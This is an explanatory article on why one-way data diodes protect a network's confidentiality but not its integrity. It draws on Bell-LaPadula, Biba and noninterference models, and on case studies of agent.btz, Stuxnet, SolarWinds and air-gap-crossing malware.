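# Why one-way data flow protects confidentiality but not integrity

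## What is a one-way link, and what does it guarantee?

A data diode is a hardware link between two computer networks that carries data in only one direction. It is named after the electronic component that passes current in only one direction. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use data diodes to bring outside data into classified networks, and nuclear power plants use them to shield safety-critical systems, according to *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026). A diode that points into a classified network stops secrets from leaving through that link, but it lets in anything sent through it, including a virus or a doctored software update.

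### High side, low side and the gap between them

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) calls the more sensitive or trusted of two linked networks the high side and the less trusted one the low side. If an agency links its Secret network to the Internet, the Secret network is the high side. Moving data from low to high is import, and moving it from high to low is export.

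Confidentiality means that information reaches only those authorised to have it. Integrity means that nobody without authorisation changes or influences data or systems. A spy who copies a war plan breaches its confidentiality, while a spy who alters it breaches its integrity, even without taking any information out. Security people usually list a third property, availability, which means that authorised users can reach a system when they need it.

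The simplest way to protect a high side is to connect it to nothing. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems, so data moves between them only on carried media such as disks and USB sticks. But people on the high side still need data from outside. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems acknowledges in its *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025), a certification document for a network-separation product, that full separation hurts productivity because some up-to-date data exists only on the less secure network.

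Someone can copy a file to a disk on the low side, carry it over and load it on the high side. If the disk stays there, data has flowed only from low to high, as it would through a diode. Curt Nilsen's *Method for transferring data from an unsecured computer to a secured computer*, a patent from the US government laboratory Sandia, describes this routine, in which a floppy disk that has been inside a secured computer becomes "classified" and may never go back into an unsecured one. The direction depends on people following that rule, since a disk can carry data both ways. The disk also brings in whatever is on it, so the Australian Signals Directorate treats removable media as a temporary connection between the two networks, with the same risks as a connection, including malware that crosses air gaps.

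Nilsen's complaints about disks were mostly practical. Carrying them between computers is hard to automate, the secure computer never has current data, and an office that imports a lot uses many disks. Story and den Besten consider a diode more secure than a USB stick as well as easier to use. That seems right for secrecy, because a diode physically blocks outgoing data, while secrecy with a disk depends on people handling it properly. The security advantage is less clear for incoming data. According to the Australian guide, temporary connections have a smaller attack surface because they do not persist, and a permanent link without further controls is likely to undermine the benefit of the air gap.

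Government laboratories did much of the early work on one-way links. Fred Cohen's *Designing provably correct information networks with digital diodes* (1988) is the earliest known paper on the idea. According to *Starlight*, a short history by Australia's defence research organisation, DST Group, Mark Anderson was the principal inventor in 1992 of Starlight, a device that let people at secure computers use insecure networks such as the Internet. DST Group, then called DSTO, licensed the technology for sale in 1996, and by October 2002 more than 4,500 of the devices were in daily use. Nilsen came to the problem from arms control. According to Sandia's *One-way network link keeps systems secure*, he wanted to give unclassified monitoring data to users on both classified and unclassified systems. His patent followed in 1997, and Owl Computing Technologies first licensed the technology in 1998.

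GCSB's *Diodes* (2025), part of the security manual that New Zealand's signals-intelligence agency writes for government, now requires a diode in any one-way gateway between classification levels. The diode must be "high assurance" if the more highly classified network is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret.

### How an optical diode works

Malcolm Stevens (1999), in *An Implementation of an Optical Data Diode*, a DSTO report, built one from ordinary shop-bought parts. Fibre-optic network devices commonly talk over a pair of fibres. Each device has a light-emitting diode that sends pulses down one fibre, and a light sensor that reads pulses arriving on the other. Stevens ran a fibre from the low side's emitter to the high side's sensor and left out the fibre that would normally run back. The essential part of the device, he wrote, is the missing cable. (Some equipment sends and receives through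 a single fibre, and he ruled that out for obvious reasons.)

The low-side device works only if its own sensor receives light, and removing the return fibre leaves that sensor dark. Stevens solved this by adding a third device just to shine a carrier signal at the sensor. Story and den Besten used an optical splitter, which feeds the sender a copy of its own light, and covered the high side's transmit port with electrical tape. Their parts cost about $70 in spring 2025, while some commercial diodes cost more than $100,000.

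Sandia quotes Nilsen as saying that the data cannot go the other way "unless your photodetector turns itself into a light bulb."

### What a one-way link breaks

Most network software relies on two-way communication. Under TCP, which carries most web, mail and file traffic, two computers first exchange messages to set up a connection. The receiver then acknowledges the data it gets, and the sender retransmits anything unacknowledged. Across a diode, the first message never gets a reply, so the connection cannot open. The usual method for finding another computer's hardware address also needs a reply, so Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand.

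The standard fix is to have software on each side imitate the missing partner. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021), a paper on industrial control systems, describes this arrangement for a diode that points outward, and it works the same way for one that points in. A proxy on the sending side acts as the receiver. It accepts the connection, acknowledges the data and passes the contents to the one-way link. A proxy on the receiving side acts as the original sender. It opens a new connection to the destination, and any reply stops at that proxy. The acknowledgements that the sending application gets therefore mean only that the nearby proxy has the data, and the sending side gets no confirmation that anything crossed the link.

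The software uses UDP across the diode itself, a simpler protocol that sends packets without waiting for replies, and some packets get lost. In Story and den Besten's tests, netcat, a common general-purpose tool with no protection against loss, delivered 93.89% of 10,000 billion-bit transfers through their diode intact. The fibre rarely caused the losses. On Linux, 99.99% of the packets lost in their baseline tests were lost because the receiving program read too slowly and its buffer overflowed. The remaining losses, roughly one packet in 50 million, tended to cluster.

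A faster reader or a slower sender prevents most packet loss. Repetition or forward error correction can handle the rest. Pydiode, the program that Story and den Besten wrote, uses repetition. It sends data in chunks of 100 packets and sends every chunk twice, so no data is lost if up to 100 consecutive packets go missing. With forward error correction, the sender adds extra packets computed from the data, and the receiver uses them to rebuild missing ones. This uses less bandwidth than repetition. The open-source program lidi adds 2% by default, while sending everything twice adds 100%. But lidi was unreliable at its default settings and needed tuning. Pydiode ran 46% slower than the tuned lidi.

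Neither can guarantee delivery, because the high side cannot ask the low side to resend anything. The US Naval Research Laboratory built devices that kept a narrow channel open for acknowledgements. This gives up part of the diode's protection, because it creates a return path, a route by which high-side data can reach the low side.

### One file, from server to user

Stevens's prototype shows the whole trip. Suppose someone on the low side wants to send a document to a colleague on the high side.

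1. The sender gives the file's name to a program on the low-side server. The program waits until no other program is using the diode, then takes a serial number for the transfer.
2. It sends a small packet that announces what is coming: the type of data, its length, where it comes from, where it is going, and the serial number.
3. It sends the file itself as a stream of UDP packets, with pauses between them if the receiver is slow, and then a closing packet. The low-side server keeps a record of the transfer, and possibly a copy.
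4. The light crosses the fibre. On the high-side server, a program that listens for announcements starts a separate process to collect the file.
5. That process stores the file in a temporary directory and logs the serial number. The software then delivers the file to the colleague.
6. A checking program later scans the log for gaps or damage and lists the serial numbers that need sending again.

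Somebody then has to get that list to the low side, and Stevens specified that they should not do it electronically. An electronic reply could open a covert channel, a way of signalling through something not designed to carry data. For example, a list of "missing" files could spell out a message. In Nilsen's design, the secure computer sounded an alarm when both copies of a transmission contained errors, so that an operator could arrange another attempt.

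These checks detect only damage in transit. Pydiode, for instance, ends each transfer with a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the data. The receiver computes its own digest and compares the two. A match shows that the file arrived unchanged, but the digests also match if somebody infected the file before step 1.

### The guarantee

The guarantee is that no data moves from the high side to the low side over this link. Stevens based it on two physical facts: no fibre runs from the high side's emitter to the low side's sensor, and nobody has replaced the high side's sensor with a part that can also emit light. An inspector can check both without reading any code. Someone must still guard the equipment, since anyone who can reach it can re-cable it or run a wire around it.

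A one-way link protects confidentiality even if the proxies, operating systems and error correction can't be trusted. Stevens explicitly says that the high side's secrets stay in even if both computers run malicious software. An intruder who controls the receiving server can read every file there and make its network card transmit all day, but the light has no path to the low side.

A firewall, which passes or drops traffic between two networks according to rules, is not a substitute for a one-way link. An administrator can write a rule that favours one direction, but the rule is software and the cable underneath still runs both ways. Story and den Besten point out that an attacker who finds a flaw in the firewall can take it over and change the rule. Stevens drew the same conclusion from the steady supply of firewall bugs on public mailing lists, and doubted that anyone would ever assure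 firewalls to a high level of trust. Firewalls also need regular firmware upgrades, while diodes seldom need a patch.

The guarantee covers only one link. A disk carried out of the building, or a second cable somewhere else, is a separate return path that the diode does not block. GCSB is careful to say that, because a diode forces incoming and outgoing data onto separate paths, it is "much more difficult" for an attacker to launch an attack and extract information by the same path.

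The guarantee also covers only the direction of data flow, not its content. Stevens warned that an attacker could send executable code through the diode and, if it somehow ran on the high side, destroy or manipulate data there or overload the system. He also gave the example of a Word 6.0 document containing a macro virus, a growing nuisance in 1999. He noted that any method of importing data carries these threats, and he recommended packet filters and virus checkers around the diode. Those are software, and he did not claim that they provide anything like the assurance of the missing fibre.

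## Why does the link that keeps secrets in also let corruption in?

Even a better diode would let in Stevens's macro virus. Keeping data secret and keeping it trustworthy require information to move in opposite directions, so a link that meets the rules for one usually breaks the rules for the other. Researchers at MITRE, a company that does research for the US government, had written down both sets of rules by 1977.

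### The rules for secrecy

The US Air Force wanted a shared computer that could hold classified information, with a proof that it kept that information from people without clearance. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE wrote the best-known rules for such a machine, in reports that Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, dates to 1973 and 1976. Every file has a level, such as Unclassified or Secret. Every running program has a level too, which cannot exceed the clearance of the person running it. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, reduces the model to two rules:

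- A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's (no read up).
- A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's (no write down).

The reading rule is intuitive. The writing rule is needed because some programs do more than their users know. In Sandhu's example, Tom lets Dick read a private file but wants to keep it from Harry. Harry gives Dick a text editor that works properly but also copies Tom's file, without Dick's knowledge, into a new file that Harry can read. Suppose Tom and Dick work at Secret and Harry has no clearance. If Dick runs the editor at Secret, the writing rule stops it from writing a file that Harry can read. If he runs it at Unclassified, the reading rule stops it from opening Tom's file.

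The writing rule applies to programs, not people. An officer with a Secret clearance may write an unclassified memo because her agency trusts her to leave the secrets out, but she has to log in at the Unclassified level to do it.

Reading moves information from a file to a program, and writing moves it from a program to a file. Both rules therefore come down to one condition on the movement of information. Write C(x) for the secrecy level of x, where x can be a file, a program or a whole network:

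Information may flow from x to y only if C(x) ≤ C(y).

Dorothy Denning generalized this condition in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). In her model, levels need not be ranked in a single order. In a personnel database, salary records and medical records might carry separate labels, with neither above the other. A report that draws on both then needs a label above both, and Denning required that one such label always be lower than all the others. She also required a lowest label, for public information that may go anywhere. If information may flow from A to B and from B to C, then it may flow from A to C. Mathematicians call an ordering like this a lattice.

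This means a system has to check only one step at a time, because if no single step lowers the label, no chain of steps does. Real organisations sometimes want an exception, such as a sanitising program that takes in secret data and releases a cleaned version. Sandhu treats these exceptions as outside the lattice. Deliberately lowering a secrecy label in this way is usually called declassification.

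A diode enforces the secrecy condition between two networks in hardware. If everything on the low side is Unclassified and everything on the high side is Secret, the condition permits data to flow only from low to high, and the fibre runs only in that direction.

Under the rules, an Unclassified program may write to a Secret file that it cannot read, so it may damage or destroy Secret data, a consequence Sandhu calls curious. Some systems avoid this by letting programs write only at their own level. A Secret program can then still fetch Unclassified data by reading down. A diode prevents reading down, because a request for a file would itself be data leaving the high side. Data can therefore cross only when the low side writes up without being able to read the high side, which is the operation Sandhu warned about.

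### The rules for trust

In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), Kenneth Biba said a system had integrity if people could rely on it to keep behaving as its creator intended. He assumed that somebody had checked the system at the start, and he asked how to stop anyone from corrupting it afterwards.

One of Biba's examples was a database of interstate transport routes. Many unimportant programs use it, so everyone should be able to read it. But logistics planners would depend on it in a national emergency, so hardly anyone should be able to change it. No secrecy label achieves both. If the database is Top Secret, most users cannot read it. If it is Unclassified, any Unclassified program can overwrite it. He therefore gave every file and program an integrity level in addition to its secrecy level. The integrity level reflects the damage to the country if somebody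 sabotages it, just as the secrecy level reflects the damage if the information gets out.

Biba distinguished direct sabotage, which he compared to an assault with a knife, from indirect sabotage, which he compared to poison in food. A direct attacker changes the victim's files. An indirect attacker doctors something and waits for the victim to read it or run it. Biba's "strict integrity" policy has a rule against each:

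- A program may write to a file only if the program's integrity level is at least as high as the file's (no write up).
- A program may read a file only if the file's integrity level is at least as high as the program's (no read down).

Running a file counts as reading it, because the computer has to fetch its instructions. A program also must not start or call another program with a higher integrity level.

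Write I(x) for the integrity level of x, and the reading and writing rules again become one condition:

Information may flow from x to y only if I(x) ≥ I(y).

The rule for integrity reverses the inequality in the rule for confidentiality. To protect confidentiality, secrets may move only to places that are at least as secret, whereas to protect integrity, data may move only to places that require no more trust than the data warrants.

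Biba proved that this holds over any number of steps. Suppose that one program copies something from file 1 to file 2, another copies it from file 2 to file 3, and so on. Each program read from a file at or above its own integrity level and wrote to a file at or below it, so no file in the chain has a higher level than the one before it. The last file therefore cannot have a higher level than the first, and a virus that starts in a low-integrity file will not reach a high-integrity one, however many programs pass it along.

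The proof depends on the labels, which someone outside the system assigns. The rules also do little about honest mistakes, because a buggy program can write nonsense to a file it is allowed to change. So a flow rule can't cover all of integrity, and Sandhu claims only that such rules deal with "some aspects" of it.

Biba's looser ring policy keeps "no write up" but drops "no read down", so programs may read anything and must check whether it is sound. Biba suggested it for places where strict integrity would be too cumbersome, but he noted that, like a secrecy policy without the no-write-down rule, it doesn't give effective protection against indirect attacks. An agency that imports files through a diode and scans them on arrival is in roughly the same position. It has stopped outsiders from editing its files directly, but it relies on its scanners to detect harmful content in the files it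 imports.

### When the reader sinks to the level of what it reads

Strict integrity forbids a trusted program to read untrusted data. Biba's low-water-mark policy permits the reading and lowers the program's level instead:

new I(program) = the lower of I(program) and I(file)

In the MITRE report's example, a program at the Top Secret integrity level reads a file at the Secret integrity level. The program's level then drops to Secret, so it can no longer change Top Secret files. Biba proved that under this policy information still never moves to a higher integrity level than the one it came from, so the policy satisfies the same flow condition as strict integrity.

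He disliked it in practice. A program that read one file too many could lose the ability to write to the files it needed halfway through a job, and the only remedy was to restart it. He recommended strict integrity as easier to live with, since a program can carry on after a refusal.

Two variations are more permissive. In one, a file's level also falls when a lower-level program writes to it. The labels then show where damage might be but don't prevent it, and careless use brings everything down to the lowest level in the system. The other, which Biba offered for "generally benign" environments, lets everyone read and write freely and only records, for each file, the lowest integrity level of anything that could have affected it. He warned that such an audit reveals corruption after it happens but does not prevent it.

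These policies describe fairly well what a diode does to the network behind it. The receiving server starts with the high side's integrity level and falls to the low side's when it reads the first packet. When the colleague opens the delivered document, her word processor falls to the same level. If the policy lowers files as well as programs, everything the word processor then saves falls too. On a network that imports documents all day, few machines would probably keep their original level for long. The flow of data would then no longer give a reason to believe that the other machines are uncorrupted, although they might be.

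### Two machines and one fibre

The simplest case has one computer on each side and a diode from low to high. At each moment, each computer works out its next state from its current state and whatever has just come in:

- next low state = f(low state, low input)
- next high state = g(high state, high input, message)

The message is whatever the low computer has just put on the fibre, so it depends on the low state. The functions f and g stand for all the software on each machine. The high input, meaning what people type or load on the high side, does not appear in the line for the low computer. Low outputs therefore depend only on low inputs, while high outputs depend on both low and high inputs.

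| | Low side | High side |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Exposed to the high side | Protected from the low side |
| Integrity | Protected from the high side | Exposed to the low side |

Both protections exist because nothing flows from high to low, so the high side's secrets stay in and nobody on the high side can tamper with the low side. Both exposures come from the one flow that the diode permits, from low to high. Someone who buys a diode to bring Internet data into a Secret network seldom cares whether the Secret network can read Internet data or attack the Internet. The buyer cares about the right-hand column, where the high side has one protection and one exposure.

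Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced a precise term for the protections, noninterference, in 1982. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, defines one security domain as noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. Here, the domains are the two sides of the link. The high side is noninterfering with the low side if, for every possible history of events, deleting everything done on the high side and rerunning the rest leaves the low side's outputs unchanged.

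The proof for a diode is short. The low computer starts in the same state in both runs. At each step, f computes the low computer's next state from only its current state and the low input. Both are the same in the two runs, so the next state is too. The low computer's states and outputs therefore match throughout. The proof holds whatever f and g do, even if both machines are full of malware, which is why Stevens could say that the secrets stay in regardless.

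It does assume that the low input includes everything that reaches the low computer, which is hard to ensure on a single shared machine. Sandhu describes a Secret program that uses large amounts of memory while an Unclassified program requests memory and notes whether it gets any. The pattern of grants and refusals can carry a message, which makes memory a covert channel. He put the capacity of such channels at up to several million bits per second on machines where nobody had tried to limit them, and noted that the access rules don't address them. Two separate computers share neither memory nor a processor, so a diode between them removes these channels as well as the ordinary ones.

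An import link has to let the low side interfere with the high side, however the link is built. If nothing on the low side could change anything on the high side, the link would deliver nothing. A weather report and a virus violate noninterference equally, since both change what the high side sees. Checks on incoming data can narrow what an outsider is able to change, which may be very valuable, but they cannot turn the lower right-hand corner of the table into a guarantee like the one above it.

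### Networks that are both secret and trusted

Many classified networks need to protect both confidentiality and integrity. In Sandhu's example, a command system should keep an enemy from learning or altering a missile's target coordinates. Biba had some sympathy with using one label for both purposes when labeling people. He reasoned that someone the government trusts not to divulge information is unlikely to sabotage it, but he did not think a single label worked for data.

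If one label sets both confidentiality and integrity, C(x) and I(x) are the same number. Information may then flow from x to y only if x's level is neither higher nor lower than y's, so the two levels must be equal. Nothing may pass between a Secret network and an Unclassified one in either direction. A diode into the Secret network breaks the integrity rule, and a diode out of it breaks the secrecy rule. Obeying both rules requires complete separation, which also means that people can't carry disks across the air gap.

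Independent labels for confidentiality and integrity allow more flexibility. With two levels of each, data can be in four kinds of place, and the two conditions together determine which flows are allowed.

| From | To public, trusted | To public, untrusted | To secret, trusted | To secret, untrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, trusted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public, untrusted | No | Yes | No | Yes |
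| Secret, trusted | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Secret, untrusted | No | No | No | Yes |

This is a single lattice, with public, trusted data at the bottom and secret, untrusted data at the top. Sandhu points out that "up" is only a convention. Putting low integrity at the top of its ladder turns both rules into "information may only flow up", so a system built to enforce the secrecy rules can enforce both at once.

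An ordinary import, from a public, untrusted network to a secret, trusted one, is still forbidden, but public, trusted data may go anywhere. This includes Biba's route database and a genuine software update, which anyone may read but only the vendor should be able to change. Sandhu describes a design by Steven Lipner for an ordinary business computer that works this way. System programs have the highest integrity, and the audit trail is at the other end of the lattice, where every program may add to it and only system managers may read it. To make the design usable, Lipner had to let the managers' control programs write down, against the rules.

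An update is public and trusted when it leaves the vendor, but it can lose its trusted label on the way to the high side. If it crosses the Internet and waits on an ordinary low-side server, low-integrity programs have handled it. By Biba's proof, information passed through a series of programs can't end up with a higher integrity level than the least trusted of them. The flow rules therefore treat the copy that reaches the diode as untrusted, even if every bit is intact. To stay trusted, the update has to travel only through machines as trusted as the destination. Otherwise, the high side has to check it on arrival, typically by its digital signature, and then deliberately raise its trust label, a step called endorsement.

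The table also permits public, untrusted data to enter a place that is secret and untrusted. A diode could therefore feed an area of the high side that holds secrets but that nobody relies on, as long as nothing flows from there to the trusted part. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, recommends a similar arrangement, in which a diode brings data that is hard to inspect, such as logs and captured network traffic, into an isolated network for security monitoring. Analysts there can study a malicious log without giving it a path back to other systems. On a strict reading, though, their findings inherit the low integrity label, and a person has to decide whether to act on them.

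### Turning the link round

Operational technology is equipment that runs physical processes, as in power stations and waterworks. Its owners usually worry less about secrets than about somebody taking control. People who live downstream of a dam need to know how much water it is releasing, and the same figure feeds the system that operates the floodgates. The public should be able to read the figure but not change it.

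To protect the plant's integrity, the diode has to point outward from the plant, which is the high side because it is the more trusted network. The plant's line in the model now contains no term for the outside, so its behaviour depends only on its own inputs. Each entry in the four-way table flips. The low side can't corrupt the plant, but anything the plant holds can leak.

NCSC recommends outbound-only, one-way connections from industrial networks wherever possible, so that outside systems have less influence on the plant. This is a goal, not a minimum requirement. The simplest version combines a one-way protocol such as UDP with network rules that block incoming traffic. Where the threat or the stakes are high, NCSC suggests hardware such as a data diode, because with such hardware a mistake in the settings cannot turn two-way traffic back on.

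NCSC also describes how to share data without letting anyone in. Many plants keep a historian, a database that records readings over time. The operator copies it, one way, to a second historian in a buffer zone between the plant and the office network. Office staff then query the copy and never contact the plant. An intruder who takes over the copy can read all of it and can feed the office false figures, but has no way to send the plant a command over that link. (A manager who believes the false figures might telephone the control room, of course.)

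NCSC also recommends that all connections start from inside the plant, so that it has no open ports for outsiders to find. This sounds similar but gives much weaker protection, because a connection usually carries traffic both ways once it is open. If a computer in the plant requests a file, the reply may contain malware. In terms of the model, the plant's next state once again depends on the outside.

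In 2013 a working group led by ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, ruled out firewalls and accepted only one-way technology for connecting the most critical industrial networks, such as those for railway switching, to less critical or corporate ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also calls for data diodes in the nuclear industry.

An outward diode lets data leave the plant, which can be a problem even if none of it is classified. NCSC advises encrypting traffic at the boundary because attackers could otherwise learn from it how to affect the system. Encryption protects against an eavesdropper on the line, but not against an intruder who controls the historian copy, where the readings have to be unencrypted for the office to use them. If malware gets into the plant by some other route, it can also use the diode as a reliable way to send out anything it finds, which would be a serious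 risk for a weapons factory.

Malware on the high side cannot send secrets out through an inward diode, but malware inside a plant can still wreck it behind an outward one. The outward diode only stops outsiders from controlling the plant through that link, and malware with built-in instructions needs no outside control. NCSC gives the example of an infected laptop connected to a production network. Plants also need software updates and visits from their suppliers' engineers, all of which come in from outside. Biba limited his rules to threats from outside a system and left this gap to program verification.

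Within its limits, the outward guarantee is strong enough for operators to rely on in an emergency. NCSC advises them to plan for disconnecting a plant during an attack. A site with a diode may be able to disconnect everything else and leave the diode running, so people outside can still see its readings while the plant works in isolation.

A one-way link into a network protects that network's confidentiality but not its integrity, and a one-way link out of it does the reverse. Some networks need both protections, but NCSC calls a diode in each direction an "anti-pattern" when software on the more trusted side handles the untrusted content and manages the exchange. Each diode still carries data only one way, but data can go out through one and come back through the other, so each side's outputs again depend on the other's inputs.

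## What has entered isolated networks by one-way routes?

The best-documented attacks on isolated networks came in on USB drives, not through diodes. A USB drive is as one-way as a diode only if it stays on the high side, and most of these attacks relied on the drive going back out. They are still relevant to diodes because some attackers needed only to get malware in, while others also needed to get data out.

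### agent.btz on US military networks

In October 2008, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a signal from inside SIPRNet, the network on which the Defense and State departments send classified material below the most sensitive level. A hidden program was "beaconing", or repeatedly sending short coded messages to try to reach whoever controlled it. The program, a worm called agent.btz, had also reached JWICS, the network that carries top-secret information. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, reconstructed the episode for the *Washington Post* from interviews with about two dozen officials and other insiders.

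*Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010) traced the worm to an infected thumb drive that someone plugged into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Lynn was deputy defense secretary, and the Pentagon had kept the incident classified until then. He later said the person was importing data from the unclassified network into the classified one, according to *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict* (Garamone, 2010), a report by the Pentagon's news service.

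Nobody has established much more about how the worm got in. Nakashima's sources thought the most likely explanation was that an American in Afghanistan used a drive in an infected computer at an Internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the first infected one. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and officials suspected Russia's, which Russia denied. The worm had circulated on the Internet for months before it turned up on SIPRNet, and some former officials doubted that a spy service had aimed it at the US military. One theory was that organised criminals had written it. If the doubters are right, the worm reached a top-secret network without anyone directing it there.

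Once inside, agent.btz copied itself onto every thumb drive used in an infected machine and looked for documents to steal. But it needed instructions from a master computer about which files to take and how to send them. Lynn called the infection a "digital beachhead" from which data could be transferred to foreign servers, but officials told Nakashima that no evidence emerged that the worm ever reached its master computer or put secret documents in enemy hands.

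NSA analysts used this dependence against the worm by programming a server to answer its beacon with an order to shut down, and the copy on their test machine went dormant. The military still had to take infected computers offline one by one, clean them and reformat their disks. The clean-up took nearly 14 months, according to Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide, which annoyed officers who used them to fetch combat imagery and share reports.

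A diode in place of the drives would probably have kept this worm out, because transfer software like Stevens's sends a named file, while a thumb drive also carries whatever malware has written to it, including files its owner never chose to copy. The diode's one-way flow would not have stopped the worm if it had been hidden in the named file. It would have made a clear difference to what could leave the network, since drives that move back and forth between networks can carry documents as well as worms.

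### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, attacked programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps, motors and valves. Most analysts think the target was Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, describes Stuxnet's final goal as changing the code on the controllers so that they worked as the attacker intended, and hiding the changes from the operators.

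Engineers write the controllers' code on ordinary Windows computers and load it from there. Most of those computers had no outside network connection, so Stuxnet spread in several ways. It moved between machines on a local network through flaws in Windows, and it infected removable drives to get from there to a programming laptop that was never connected to an untrusted network. It also infected project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program the controllers.

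The attackers could use a command server to control copies of Stuxnet that had an Internet connection. They could not count on the target computer having one, so they put everything the sabotage required into the program itself. A newer copy could get in by the same routes as the original, and infected machines on a local network passed updates to each other. Neither the sabotage nor the updates required a message to leave the plant.

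An earlier version of Stuxnet is the clearest example of how little a diode would have helped. *Stuxnet 0.5*, a later Symantec report, describes this version, which replicated only through Step 7 project files. It infected project archives on an infected computer's own disk and on any removable drive inserted into that computer. It then spread only when people shared those files, on a drive or by email.

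A plant's engineers would want to import project files. An infected one sent through a diode would have arrived intact, with matching digests, and infected the computer that opened it. A diode would have stopped the later version from spreading directly between machines, because that depends on two-way network connections, but it would not have stopped the infected project files or the sabotage that followed. An outward diode would not have helped either, because the drives bypassed it.

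### A corrupted update with a valid signature

Lynn warned in 2010 that attackers could insert rogue code into software during development, including logic bombs, which lie dormant and then cause a sudden malfunction. Attackers later got into the systems of SolarWinds, an American company, and added a back door to its network-monitoring product, Orion, before the company packaged it. SolarWinds signed the compromised updates with its own digital certificate and released them between March and June 2020. Up to about 18,000 customers installed one, including US government departments. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

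A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of the signing key and has not changed since it was signed. Both were true of the Orion updates, so endorsing them because of their signature would have wrongly marked corrupted software as trustworthy. Biba's rules depend on somebody having checked the software at the start, and the Orion updates were corrupted before they received any integrity label.

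On an ordinary network, the back door then stayed quiet for up to two weeks before looking up an Internet address under a domain that the attackers controlled. The address contained an encoded form of the victim's network name, so these requests showed the attackers who had installed the update. They went no further with most victims, but for a small number the reply sent the back door to a command server, from which the attackers gave it instructions and installed more tools.

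If a classified network had imported the same update through a diode, staff would have downloaded it on the low side, sent it across and installed it. The back door would have run on a server that watches the whole network, usually with wide access to other machines. After two weeks it would have made its request, but the request could not have left the network, so the attackers would not have learned that they had got in. They also could not have sent commands as planned, because their commands travelled as replies to those requests.

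This would have protected an isolated site from the espionage but not from the loss of integrity, because a foreign service's code would still have been running on a trusted server. The site would have escaped damage only because these attackers wanted information and wrote a program that waited for orders. A program with a built-in date and destructive routine would have run on schedule. Attackers who controlled the vendor's build system for months could also have put new instructions in the next update, since a site that accepted one update would probably accept another. They would have had no way to check whether anything had happened.

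### Malware built to cross an air gap

Some attackers design malware for isolated networks. The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 sets of such malware it could find in the public record, four of which had come to light in the first half of 2020. All 17 attacked Windows and used USB drives to get data across the air gap. ESET attributed every one to the kind of well-resourced, persistent group that often works for a state.

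ESET sorted the ways in which the malicious code first ran on an isolated computer into three kinds:

- The code runs by itself when someone connects the drive, usually through a flaw in Windows. The best-known example is a flaw in the handling of shortcut files, which Stuxnet exploited.
- A user runs the code without knowing it, for instance by opening a doctored document or a software installer that someone has tampered with.
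- A person with access to the computer runs the code on purpose.

A diode would disrupt some of these methods more than others. Attacks that rely on Windows reacting to an inserted drive mostly wouldn't work without one. More than 75% of the frameworks used malicious shortcut files or Windows's autorun feature, either to get in or to spread, so replacing drives with a diode would have disrupted a lot of them. But a doctored document works just as well after passing through a diode, and a diode wouldn't stop a person who is willing to run malware on purpose, because that person is already on the high side.

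Most of the frameworks were what ESET calls connected, meaning that malware on an Internet-connected computer loaded the USB drives and passed whatever came back to the attackers. Others needed someone on site to prepare and collect the drives. About half of the frameworks could only send information out, so the attackers could not update the malware on the isolated side or give it commands. That malware ran a fixed list of tasks, usually reconnaissance and file theft. The other frameworks could also carry commands in, though most accepted only a few, such as stealing files that matched a pattern.

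Even the simplest of these spying tools therefore needed the drive to go back. With an inward diode and no removable media, all 17 would have lost the route they used to get information out. (Some might have found a substitute, and researchers have demonstrated many covert channels across air gaps, but ESET found no publicly confirmed attack that used one.)

ESET concluded that all 17 frameworks were for espionage, with sabotage in at least one case. But ESET counted only malware with a hidden offline channel that could at least carry data out to the attacker, which would have excluded a program that went in, broke something and never reported back. The finding therefore does not show that attackers on isolated networks are rarely interested in sabotage. SecurityWeek's list of the 17 also includes Stuxnet, whose final goal was sabotage, according to Symantec.

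### Drives that go back and forth

The way a USB drive serves as a return path is clearest in ESET's later work on GoldenJackal, a spying group that it has not tied to any government. In October 2024 ESET described tools that the group had used against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019. One of them, which ESET named GoldenDealer, ran on both sides of the gap. It tried to reach an Internet address every 15 minutes, and if it got no answer it treated the computer as isolated. The attack worked roughly like this:

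1. Someone plugs a USB drive into an infected computer that has Internet access. Malware copies GoldenDealer to the drive, along with a program that probably looks like an ordinary folder.
2. The drive goes to an isolated computer, where someone clicks on the false folder. GoldenDealer installs itself and writes details of the machine to the drive, including its users, running processes and installed programs.
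3. The drive goes back to the connected computer. GoldenDealer sends the details to the attackers' server, which replies with one or more programs for the isolated machine.
4. The drive returns to the isolated computer, and GoldenDealer runs the new programs. Nobody has to click on anything this time.

GoldenDealer used a drive to carry data between connected and isolated computers only if the drive had already been in both. It marked the drive by changing one letter in its boot record on the connected side and a different letter on the isolated side. A drive with both marks was one that people routinely carried across the gap.

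ESET never found out how the group got into the first computer. It did not see the program that made the false folder, and inferred its behaviour from a similar tool that the group used later. On the connected computer, it found a tool that collected documents from USB drives and sent them to the attackers, but it did not find the tool that must have copied the documents onto them from the isolated machine. The account of how documents left that machine is therefore partly inferred, though the inference is strong.

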